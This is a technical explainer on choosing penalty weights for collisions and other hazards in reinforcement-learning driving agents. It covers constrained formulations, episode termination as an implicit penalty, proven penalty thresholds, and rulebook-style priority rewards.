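# Choosing penalty weights for collisions and other driving hazards in reinforcement learning

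## How a driving hazard becomes a number in the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In driving research, the agent steers and brakes a car, nearly always a simulated one. It learns about danger only through the reward. The designer chooses how much to subtract for a crash, for leaving the road, and for passing too close to a pedestrian. These penalties are on the same scale as the reward for reaching the destination, so each one also sets how much danger the agent will accept to get there.

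*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) trains an agent to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The route is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and, in most training runs, a pedestrian who crosses. Every 0.2 seconds the agent receives the state, which describes its speed, steering, position in the lane, bearing to the route, and what object is nearby and how far away it is. The agent then picks one of nine actions, such as left with brake or straight with throttle. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. After each action the agent receives a reward equal to the metres of progress, minus 0.1 for the time used, minus 0.4 if it stood still needlessly, plus 50 if it reached the goal. An episode is one run, from the start until something ends it.

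The agent does not maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Irfan and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.98. A car at a steady 5 metres per second covers one metre per decision and earns 0.9 each time. Without discounting, a clean loop of 232 decisions earns 232 × 0.9 + 50 = 258.8, where the 50 is the goal bonus. Discounted to the start, the loop is worth about 45, including less than half a point from the goal bonus. An agent trained this way is rather short-sighted, which matters for every penalty below.

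### Inside the reward or beside it

A designer can account for a hazard at two points in this scheme, most often in the reward itself. When the simulator reports the event, the formula subtracts a fixed amount, the event penalty. The size of the penalty is called the severity weight because designers intend it to reflect how bad the event is relative to others. Suppose a decision gains 1.2 metres while a corner of the car is in the oncoming lane, and the event penalty for that is 1. The reward is 1.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, and the agent's learning algorithm receives only this total.

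Because the reward terms are added together, enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if that leads to more reward. The agent may also choose the collision because the penalty has the wrong scale, or because its estimates of future reward are poor in unfamiliar situations.

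The alternative is a safety cost, a signal separate from the reward, whose expected total the agent must hold below a limit. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) defines for driving in the standard way:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. The cost can be as simple as 1 when the car leaves the road and 0 otherwise. The designer then chooses how much of the hazard to tolerate instead of choosing a penalty weight. If the cost sum is undiscounted, d = 0.01 allows one road departure per hundred episodes on average. But with γ = 0.98, a departure 100 decisions into the drive adds only 0.13 to the sum, so d is no longer simply the frequency of departures.

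In practice the two approaches are more alike than their definitions suggest. Algorithms usually solve the constrained problem by maximising r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. The term λc is therefore a penalty whose weight is set during training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) notes the similarity but uses ordinary penalties, citing earlier work on the drawbacks of constrained training, which does not work with every family of learning algorithm and handles only some kinds of limit.

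### An event table and the choices behind it

Irfan and colleagues put their penalties in the reward. In their scheme a collision means contact with a vehicle or a pedestrian, and it ends the episode. They also list five non-collision hazards, dangerous or unlawful events without contact:

| Hazard | Condition | Penalty | Ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road departure | The car's midpoint has left the road | 100 | yes |
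| Failure to yield | The car does at least 1.5 m/s although a pedestrian no more than 4 m away is in its path or stepping into it | 1 | no |
| Offside excursion | One corner of the car reaches into the oncoming lane | 1 | no |
| Lane-edge contact | One corner hangs over the edge of the road but the midpoint does not | 1 | no |
| Insufficient clearance | Less than 2 m to something in front, or less than 1 m to something at the side | 1 | no |

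The table has no row for red lights, so this agent receives no penalty for running one. This omission is common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, cites about seventy papers with a collision penalty and seven with a penalty for breaking traffic rules.

Each hazard that gets a row in the table needs a rule for when it has occurred. Under the table's rule for yielding, a car that creeps past a pedestrian three metres ahead at 1.4 metres per second has yielded, but one moving at 1.5 has not. Deciding which contacts count as collisions also takes judgement. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark of driving behaviour, counts a collision against the car only if the car was at fault. This includes driving into a vehicle ahead, but not being hit by another vehicle while standing still. A sideways contact counts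 only if the car was changing lanes, which the benchmark treats as overlapping two or more lanes while drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user always counts. These rules are easy to apply in a simulator because it holds the exact position of every object. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a physical car at one-tenth scale and had to infer collisions from a laser scanner. They counted a crash when the car's own position showed as occupied for three consecutive steps.

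The designer must also choose the size of the penalty. The simplest choice is one constant for every collision, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers set a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a vehicle. Others scale the penalty by speed. One formula in the review subtracts x(v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact and x is a constant. With v in metres per second, going from 5 to 10 roughly quadruples the penalty, from 25.5x to 100.5x. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), which trains an agent in CARLA, uses 1 + v, which grows only linearly with speed. Penalties can also begin before contact, for instance when the time to collision at current speeds drops below a threshold. Even with scaling, the designer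 must still choose x relative to everything else in the reward.

The total penalty for a hazard depends on how long it lasts as well as on the size of each penalty. The event table applies to each decision, so two seconds with a corner of the car in the oncoming lane is ten decisions and a total penalty of 10, or about 9.1 after discounting. If the decision interval is halved to 0.1 seconds, the same two seconds add up to 20 before discounting, while the penalty for leaving the road is still 100. Discounting also limits the total, since a penalty of 1 at every decision, forever, sums to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. Seen from any one moment, driving on the wrong side for any length of time is therefore penalized less than leaving the road once, which may not be what the designers intended.

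Penalizing by event instead of by time step avoids some of this. The benchmark *VehicleArena* (2026) groups repeated detections into single events before scoring them. If a car blocks an intersection, it deducts points after three seconds and again every five seconds while the blockage lasts. These rules grade finished drives; during training, repeated penalties can cause a different problem. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) let simulated cars continue after a collision and collect further penalties. They warn that an untrained agent, driving almost at random, hits things far more often than it reaches its goal, and its estimates can become so pessimistic that it learns to freeze. Their remedy is enough random exploration early in training for the agent to reach some goals as well.

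A single decision can also involve several hazards. For example, a car moving at 2 metres per second passes 0.8 metres from a pedestrian who is stepping into its path, with one corner of the car over the centre line. The car has failed to yield, made an offside excursion and left insufficient clearance. Irfan and colleagues apply only the highest label in their list, with a single penalty of 1, so a car already over the line gets no further penalty for crowding the pedestrian. Adding the penalties would give 3, and *From Imitation to Exploration* does this for the events that end its episodes. But when three definitions overlap, adding can penalise three times what a witness would call one mistake. As a compromise, *VehicleArena* deducts only the most severe item in a pedestrian encounter.

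### Ending the episode is a penalty too

The right-hand column of the table looks like bookkeeping, but it carries a charge of its own. Irfan and colleagues train by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. After each decision the algorithm moves that estimate towards

r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and d (no relation to the cost limit above) is 1 for a terminal event, one that ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. When d is 1 the second term vanishes, and with it everything the agent might have earned further along the route.

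Put the car 100 metres from the goal, at a steady 5 metres per second with no hazards to come. These are the returns for different outcomes of the next decision, worked out from the published reward and discount factor:

| Next decision | Return |
|---|---|
| Stays on the road | 45.8 |
| Stays on the road, one minor hazard | 44.8 |
| Leaves the road, pays 100, drives on as if nothing had happened | −54.2 |
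| Leaves the road, pays nothing, episode ends | 0.9 |
| Leaves the road, pays 100, episode ends | −99.1 |

Leaving the road therefore scores 144.9 less than staying on it. The designer's penalty accounts for 100 of that. The other 44.9 is reward lost because the run ends, and deleting the penalty would not restore it. Irfan and colleagues separate the two effects in the same way when they replay their training log with the penalties removed and the endings kept. In their set-up, a run also stops at the cap of 600 decisions, but d stays at 0, so running out of time does not reduce the estimate.

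The forfeited part depends on how much the agent has learned. An agent that has barely begun to learn can expect little reward from the rest of the drive, so it loses little when the episode ends. The forfeited part can even be negative. A car that needlessly stands still receives −0.5 per decision from the time and standstill penalties combined, which adds up to about −25 if it never moves again. If the agent has learned nothing better, ending the episode saves it about 25 points. A penalty of 100 still outweighs that gain, but with a penalty of 20 the agent would do better by driving off the road.

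Honda and colleagues call the forfeited reward a "hidden collision penalty". Their small car can back away from the wall after a crash and resume driving within seconds, but standard training ends the episode at the crash. In a simulated copy of their indoor track, returns far from any collision were about 26. Just before a collision, the return dropped almost to zero under the standard treatment, but by only about a third when they counted the driving after recovery. The difference between those two returns, about 17 points, is the hidden penalty. The explicit penalty is ten times the car's speed divided by 10 metres per second, which comes to 3 at the track's speed limit. The faster the car recovers, the larger the hidden penalty, because ending the episode forfeits more driving.

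The agent with the larger effective penalty crashed more often. On that track, the agent with the standard treatment crashed in 70% of test episodes, while an agent whose estimates resumed after the crash, discounted for the actual recovery time, crashed in 3%. Honda and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy: the standard agent's estimates smoothed over the sudden drop at the wall, just where precision mattered. But the better agent also had a correction that stabilises learning, and without it that agent crashed in 50% of episodes. When training treated recovery as instantaneous, leaving only the small written penalty, the agent crashed every time. A full-sized car does not bounce off a wall and drive on two seconds later, so for ordinary roads ending the episode is probably the better model of a serious crash, though it still adds to the effective penalty.

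A designer can even discourage collisions solely by ending the car's episode. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a setting in their simulator that removes a car when it collides and subtracts nothing from its reward. The car can then reach its goal only by not crashing, and its early estimates stay near zero instead of falling. Such a reward function contains no collision penalty, so a reader who looked only at the listed weights would wrongly conclude that collisions have no consequence for the car.

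So the ratio between two weights is harder to interpret than it looks. By the weights alone, one road departure equals 100 minor hazards. With 100 metres to go, it equals about 145 minor hazards, or about 16 if each lasts two seconds. The same table gives a weight of 1 to a metre of progress, a moment of failing to yield to a pedestrian, and a moment with a corner of the car over the edge of the tarmac. Irfan and colleagues chose these figures for an experiment on explaining an agent's decisions and do not claim that they measure harm, but the agent still trains on them. It is unclear whether the 100 to 1 ratio reflects injuries, the law or what a passenger would tolerate, or is only a setting under which the training happened to work.

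## Proofs about how large one penalty must be

For a single hazard weighed against the ordinary rewards of driving, one can prove how large the penalty must be to ensure that an agent with the best possible policy never causes the hazard when it could have avoided it. The proof compares the most a reckless agent could earn with the least a careful one could earn, and the penalty must be large enough to offset the difference. The proof doesn't take into account how much harm the hazard does.

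*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the simplest proof. The designer lists the states that count as violations, such as contact with a pedestrian. A state is irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. The paper's example is a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that braking at once can't prevent a collision. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that a violation follows an unsafe action within H steps. For a car, H is roughly the number of decisions it makes while braking to a standstill.

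To keep the algebra short, the proof turns the single penalty into an endless one. After a violation the agent stays where it is and receives −C at every step, for ever. An unsafe action can then earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever:

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations for ever. Even at the lowest reward every time, that is worth at least

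r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough when the unsafe total is below the safe one. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 50. Then γ^H is 0.605, and C must exceed 1/0.605 − 1, or about 0.65 per step. Most training runs charge for a crash only once. An endless −C is worth C/(1 − γ), so the equivalent single penalty is about 65. This is how that single penalty changes with H and γ:

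| Discount factor | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 1,930 | 376,000 |
| 0.98 | 11.2 | 87 | 327 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 65 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 51 | 105 |

As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches H, because the penalty only has to cancel the reward of 1 per step that the agent collects before the crash. An agent with a lower γ discounts the future penalty more heavily, so the penalty must be larger, and the threshold grows exponentially with H. Halving the decision interval doubles H. If γ stays at 0.99, this raises the threshold from 65 to 173, or to 87 if the reward per step is also halved.

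The pattern changes when rewards can be negative. With rewards between −1 and 1, the threshold at H = 50 is about 231 for γ = 0.99 and about 1,100 for γ = 0.999. The worst safe course loses 1 at every step forever, and a crash would end those losses. An agent with γ closer to 1 discounts future losses less, so the penalty must be larger to make crashing the worse option.

The bound can be applied to the penalty of 100 for leaving the road in Irfan and colleagues' simulated car. At speeds up to 5 metres per second, the best ordinary reward is 0.9 and the worst is −1.5, for standing still with a corner over the line. The goal bonus doesn't count, since a car that is bound to leave the road cannot collect it. If the car leaves the road one second, or five decisions, after its last chance to stay on it, the threshold is about 88, and 100 is enough. If it leaves two seconds after, the threshold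 is about 102, and 100 is slightly too small for the guarantee to hold. The agent might still stay on the road, because the bound assumes the worst about everything at once.

### What the agent stands to lose

The careful agent in that proof is implausibly unlucky, earning the lowest possible reward for ever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use a more realistic figure: the return of the best safe policy, starting from the worst state in which safety is still possible. Call that return V_min. Let R_u be the highest reward available on the way to failure, R_s the lowest reward for a safe action, and T the longest that an irrecoverable state can last before failure. In their version failure ends the run and costs a single penalty, which must exceed

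p* = [R_u(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_u − R_s)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

With the earlier numbers (T = 49, because the unsafe action itself takes a step) and V_min = 0, this gives a threshold of about 66, almost the same result. But if the worst safe state has a value of 40 out of a possible 100, the threshold drops to about 0.8. The agent is then deterred almost entirely by the return it would lose by crashing, as with the terminal events in the previous section. This may help to explain why the driving agent in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) learned safe policies with a collision penalty of zero, provided that no reward followed a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* attributes this result to its reward shaping, which steers the agent away from risk before contact.

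Unlike the simpler bound, the proof by Massiani and colleagues also shows that above p*, the best policy under the penalty is the best of all policies that never fail. Raising the penalty further doesn't change that policy, so in theory the penalty can't be too large.

Their smallest example is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per second while it stands on the shelf, gains 1 per second while it falls, and receives the penalty when it hits the floor. It can stop its losses safely by driving to the far end, five seconds away. If the robot looks about one second ahead, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall and 39 for a three-second fall. Looking further ahead lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the one-second fall, the threshold is 27 with a horizon of a quarter of a second, 4.3 with two seconds, and 5.4 with ten. It rises again because a robot with a long horizon also counts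 all the losses during the drive to safety.

They advise penalising the earliest unsafe state in the chain. For a car, this means applying the penalty when it can no longer stop in time, rather than on contact. A penalty on short time to collision does roughly this, although it also penalises cars that could still have swerved.

The penalty needed depends on the ordinary reward as well as the timing. In a simplified satellite model with γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, whatever the speed. The penalty had to be 111 to make this reward safe, because the satellite could collect it while already bound to crash or drift out of range. When they rewarded only the resting point at the right altitude, any penalty above zero was enough. A reward for driving fast regardless of what is ahead has the same fault as the altitude reward, because a car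 can collect it when a crash is already unavoidable.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Both formulas need the longest time between an unsafe action and the failure, which designers rarely know. Thomas and colleagues choose H themselves (10 in their experiments) and let the program recompute C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this guess. They drop discounting and assume that every run ends, either at a goal or in an unsafe state. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, even if that minimum is above zero.

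They call their threshold the Minmax penalty. Written as a reward, it is

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/κ}

The diameter, D, is the expected number of steps that the slowest policy takes to end a run from the worst starting state. Controllability, κ, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. It is the smallest value, across all pairs of policies, of the largest difference in their chances of ending safely from the same state. An agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in reward by taking an unsafe way out, which raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least κ, so a penalty of (R_max − R_min)D/κ cancels the gain. With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 50, this penalty is 50 if κ = 1 and 500 if κ = 0.1. Because D covers the longest drive and not just the last seconds before a crash, the penalty could easily reach the hundreds on a real route.

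The definition is flawed because, taken literally, it makes κ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same goal, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. The accompanying theorem, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, is also too strong. If an agent is one step from two exits, a safe one worth 1 and an unsafe one worth 0, the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent would take the safe exit without any penalty. The Minmax penalty is better treated as large enough when κ is above zero than as the smallest penalty that works.

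During training, the algorithm sets the penalty without computing D or κ. It records the lowest and highest returns that the agent has predicted for any state. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest prediction minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen if that is lower. If the predictions have ranged from −3 to 8, the reward for the next crash is −11. This treats κ as 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the estimate corrects itself, since each accidental failure lowers the predictions and so increases the penalty. They tested this in a small grid with a lava square, where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. More randomness led to a larger learned penalty, but also to more frequent failures, because the agent started next to the lava.

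Their main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the run with a reward of −1. They compared trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, with and without the Minmax penalty. They also ran two constrained methods with the safety cost limit set to zero: the same algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation. Over ten training runs, the standard algorithm and both constrained methods earned high returns but kept colliding. Adding the Minmax penalty cut the failure rate sharply but lowered returns somewhat. This is decent evidence that a well-sized penalty can compete with a constraint, though constrained policy optimisation was not a strong baseline. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed it.

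### When a crash is only probable

The word "never" in these proofs depends on certainty. Suppose that overtaking now gains an agent g in expected return and raises the probability of a crash by Δ. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that maximises expected return overtakes whenever

g > Δ × (penalty + forfeited return)

If the penalty and the forfeited return total 65, and overtaking gains 1, the agent accepts any added risk below about 1.5%. If they total 10,000, it accepts any added risk below 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but no finite penalty makes it zero, and almost every manoeuvre on a road carries some risk.

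Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes in an appendix. They allow actions whose risk of ever leading to a violation, given the best possible driving afterwards, is below p. They assume that every other action has a probability of at least q of leading to a violation within H steps. Their algebra gives a finite threshold only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also remark that q cannot exceed p, so the condition never holds. The argument can still work if there is a clear gap in risk between safe and dangerous actions. With p = 0.01, q = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the single penalty is about 240. It rises to about 680 at p = 0.2, and p = 0.3 is close to the point where no penalty is enough. Driving often lacks such a gap, since the risk of pulling out in front of another car falls smoothly as the distance grows.

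Penalties have another weakness when the designer is willing to tolerate a fixed amount of risk, as Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example. One action is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 but leads to failure. With their discount factor and risk limit, the agent should take the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, so no penalty singles out the 10% that the designer asked for. A constrained Markov decision process can state it directly.

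The proofs also assume that the car starts somewhere safe and that a safe action is always available. Once a collision is unavoidable, a constant penalty gives the agent a reason to brake only because braking delays the crash and later penalties are discounted more. With other drivers on the road, there may be no state from which a car can rule out every collision. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to disturbances that the agent can always counter. For disturbances it cannot always counter, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend a limit on risk instead.

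### Imperfect learners and enormous penalties

These thresholds apply to optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a neural network estimates the returns. Changing the network's estimate for a state just past the point of no return also shifts its estimates for nearby safe states, but the proof requires these estimates to be independent. Thomas and colleagues extend their proof to a learned model of the world, but only if the agent assumes the worst prediction in a set that includes the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover the agents they trained, which averaged the predictions because assuming the worst was too conservative and hampered exploration.

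Soft actor-critic, the algorithm Thomas and colleagues build on, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable, multiplied by a setting called the temperature. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe under this objective, because every action keeps some probability. An unsafe action that scores 10 less than a safe one is about 0.005% as likely at a temperature of 1, but about 14% as likely at a temperature of 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the most probable action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with randomness and then have the finished agent always take that action.

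Massiani and colleagues proved that larger penalties do no harm in theory, but they advise against choosing a huge one just to be safe, because in practice it can discourage exploration and cause numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) adds that an oversized term can dominate the other objectives. If a network has to predict both −100,000 for a crash and the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 for smoother driving, training will mostly reduce its error on the crash value.

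Two small experiments, neither involving a car, gave results consistent with these proofs. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty C by hand in a simulated robot task, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning of the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in the lava grid and found that small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed convergence.

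*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a manoeuvre such as overtaking, with a return between −1 and 1 if there is no accident and −r if there is one. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by about pr. For that to outweigh the gains from overtaking briskly, r must be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return grows with pr², so a penalty this large makes the variance much larger than 1/p too.

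Suppose one overtake in 100,000 ends in an accident, and the designer sets the penalty r at a million. The average loss is then 10, which is enough to influence the agent. But the standard deviation is over 3,000, so estimating the average return to within 1 would take about ten million overtakes. A batch of 1,000 overtakes has a 99% chance of containing no accident, in which case the agent learns nothing about the penalty from it. In the rare batch with an accident, the penalty far outweighs all the other rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this argument about policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from sampled returns.

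A penalty of 65 was enough in the earlier example because one identifiable action made the crash certain, and the agent had that information. Here crashes are rare and happen by chance, and the agent has to find their causes by sampling. A simulator can make those causes easier to find by staging dangerous situations far more often than they occur on roads, but the accident rate in training then no longer matches the real one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose not to rely on the penalty for safety. In their design, a learned policy determines only what the car should try to do, to make driving comfortable, and a separate planner that does not learn enforces hard safety constraints on the car's path.

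## Ranking several hazards: weighted sums, priority rules and constraints

With several hazards, the designer has to weigh the penalties against each other as well as against the rewards of driving. A weighted sum does this by setting how many occurrences of one event are as bad as one occurrence of another. If a collision has a severity weight of 10 and crossing a lane line has a weight of 1, ten crossings are as bad as one collision. An agent that could avoid a collision only by crossing the line eleven times would therefore choose the collision. The weights rank a collision as worse only when it is compared with fewer than ten crossings.

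Some reward functions fix these rates without stating them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages a driving model's scores on all the traffic rules that apply in the current scene, and adds a bonus of up to 0.05 for the fraction it satisfies. Every rule has the same weight, so a gain on one offsets an equal loss on another. That weight falls as more rules apply, from half of the average with two rules to a tenth with ten. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses a collision penalty meant to be so large that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives". Whether it does depends on how much the other reward terms can add up to.

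### The ratio that strict priority needs

Let a collision have weight W and a minor hazard weight w, and suppose that the minor hazard can occur at most N times in an episode. The worst episode without a collision then loses Nw, and the best episode with one loses W. The collision is always worse if

W > Nw

If a less serious hazard has weight w = 1 and can occur up to N = 10 times, a weight of 11 is enough to rank a more serious hazard above it. With more than two ranks, each weight has to exceed the largest total penalty possible from all the ranks below it. If the events at each rank can occur up to N times, the weights 1, N + 1, (N + 1)² and so on work. For example, the two lowest ranks can add up to at most N + N(N + 1), which is one less than the third weight, (N + 1)².

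N is large when the penalty applies at every decision. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20-second highway episodes with ten decisions per second, or 200 decisions per episode. If a hazard could be penalized at every decision, three ranks would need weights of 1, 201 and 40,401, and seven ranks would need a top weight of about 66 trillion.

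Discounting makes this worse. In Irfan and colleagues' set-up, the penalties for a minor hazard at every decision total about 50 when discounted to the start of a run. The penalty for leaving the road is 100, but if this happens at the last of 600 decisions, discounting divides it by about 180,000. The penalty would have to be about nine million for leaving the road then to count as worse.

Even these ratios give strict priority only when outcomes are certain. With weights of 11 for a collision and 1 for a minor hazard, the agent will accept a collision risk of up to 1 in 11 to avoid a minor hazard that is otherwise certain. As with a single penalty, no finite weight reduces that risk to zero.

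Large ratios also make the lower ranks hard to learn. With a collision weight of 40,401, an error of 0.0001 in the estimated collision probability changes the estimated return by about 4, which is four times the penalty for the lowest-ranked hazard. The agent therefore can't reliably tell whether avoiding that hazard is worthwhile until its collision estimates are extremely accurate. It has to learn those estimates from rare, enormous penalties, the problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described.

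### Rulebooks and rank-preserving rewards

A lexicographic order needs no weights. It compares two outcomes on the most important rule and uses the next rule only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general version used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In this version, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this gives the lexicographic order.

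One of their examples has a stationary vehicle blocking the lane. Simplified to three options and three rules, it looks like this, with 1 for a violation:

| Option | Path blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the boundary to leave room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top rule is not to be blocked, so staying behind is the worst option however it scores on the other rules. The car stays in its lane and passes with less clearance if lane keeping comes next, but crosses the lane boundary if clearance does. Censi and colleagues got these two paths by swapping the two rules in planning experiments for a Renault Zoe.

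Most learning algorithms and many planners need a single number to maximise. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how to turn a complete ranking of N rules into one. Each rule i has a robustness ρᵢ, which is negative if the planned trajectory breaks the rule and otherwise measures how comfortably it complies. Rule 1 is the most important. The reward for the trajectory is

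R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if not, a is a constant greater than 2, and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01. Their top three rules for an ordinary road are to avoid collisions, not to cross a solid line, and not to cross a dashed line. With just these three, the satisfied rules earn 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01:

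| Rank | No collision | Solid line respected | Dashed line respected | Reward from the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 14.17 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 12.16 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 10.13 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 8.12 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 6.05 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 4.04 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 2.01 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 |

Avoiding a collision earns more (8.12) than respecting both lines (6.05). The average robustness adds or subtracts at most about 1, which separates trajectories of the same rank without changing the order of the ranks.

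A ratio of just over 2 is enough because the reward counts each rule once per trajectory, no matter how often or how long the car breaks it, so N in the earlier inequality is 1. Even with the seven rules that Veer and colleagues use at intersections, the top weight is only about 133. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to score finished drives in a benchmark. A broken rule adds 2 to the power of the number of lower-priority rules, so in a rulebook of four, a collision adds 8 and insufficient clearance on the right adds 1.

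If a violation is counted only once, a car already over the line incurs almost no further penalty for staying there. The robustness term gives it only a weak incentive to return.

Veer and colleagues tested the reward in simulation with a planner, not a trained agent, and the planner followed the ranking. When the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary car, it crossed the dashed line, or used the shoulder if another car occupied the next lane. When it could stop in time, it did, breaking only the minimum-speed rule. However, they describe the reward as highly nonlinear, with many local maxima, which are plans that no small change improves, although better ones exist. Their planner therefore scores 7,776 coarse manoeuvres first and refines the best one. A learning agent that improves its policy in small steps could get stuck at these maxima.

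The planner also treats the future movements of other road users as known, which is a more serious problem for reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises expected return has to average over possible outcomes, so the step rewards act as exchange rates again. Suppose that crossing a solid line is certain to avoid a collision and earns 10.13, while staying in the lane earns 14.17 without a crash and 6.05 with one. Leaving robustness aside, the agent stays in its lane as long as the probability of a crash is below about 50%, even though the same reward ranks known trajectories correctly.

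### Where strict priority goes wrong

An agent can keep the priority order under uncertainty by estimating each objective separately and comparing the estimates in that order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes this for driving, and *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the idea to learning from recorded data. One *LexiSafe* experiment minimises a crash cost, then a speeding cost, and then improves the reward. Another minimises the speeding cost first. Training followed the specified order both times, and *LexiSafe* reports that its policies met their cost limits "without extreme weighting".

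The main objection to strict priority is that it rules out sensible trade-offs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives lexicographic objectives from axioms, notes that they rank an infinitesimal gain in the first objective above a large gain in the second. If the first objective is a low probability of collision, the car would have to take an hour longer to reduce that probability by one in a billion. It would probably have to stay parked, since almost any drive carries a higher risk of collision.

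The usual remedy is to treat small enough risks as equal. *LexiSafe*, for example, counts a policy as safe once its cost is below a threshold. This works, but the designer must then decide how much risk is negligible, which is much like choosing the size of a penalty. If the agent instead ignores any *difference* in risk below one in a million, ten successive changes below that limit can add almost ten in a million. A fixed ceiling on the total risk avoids this problem.

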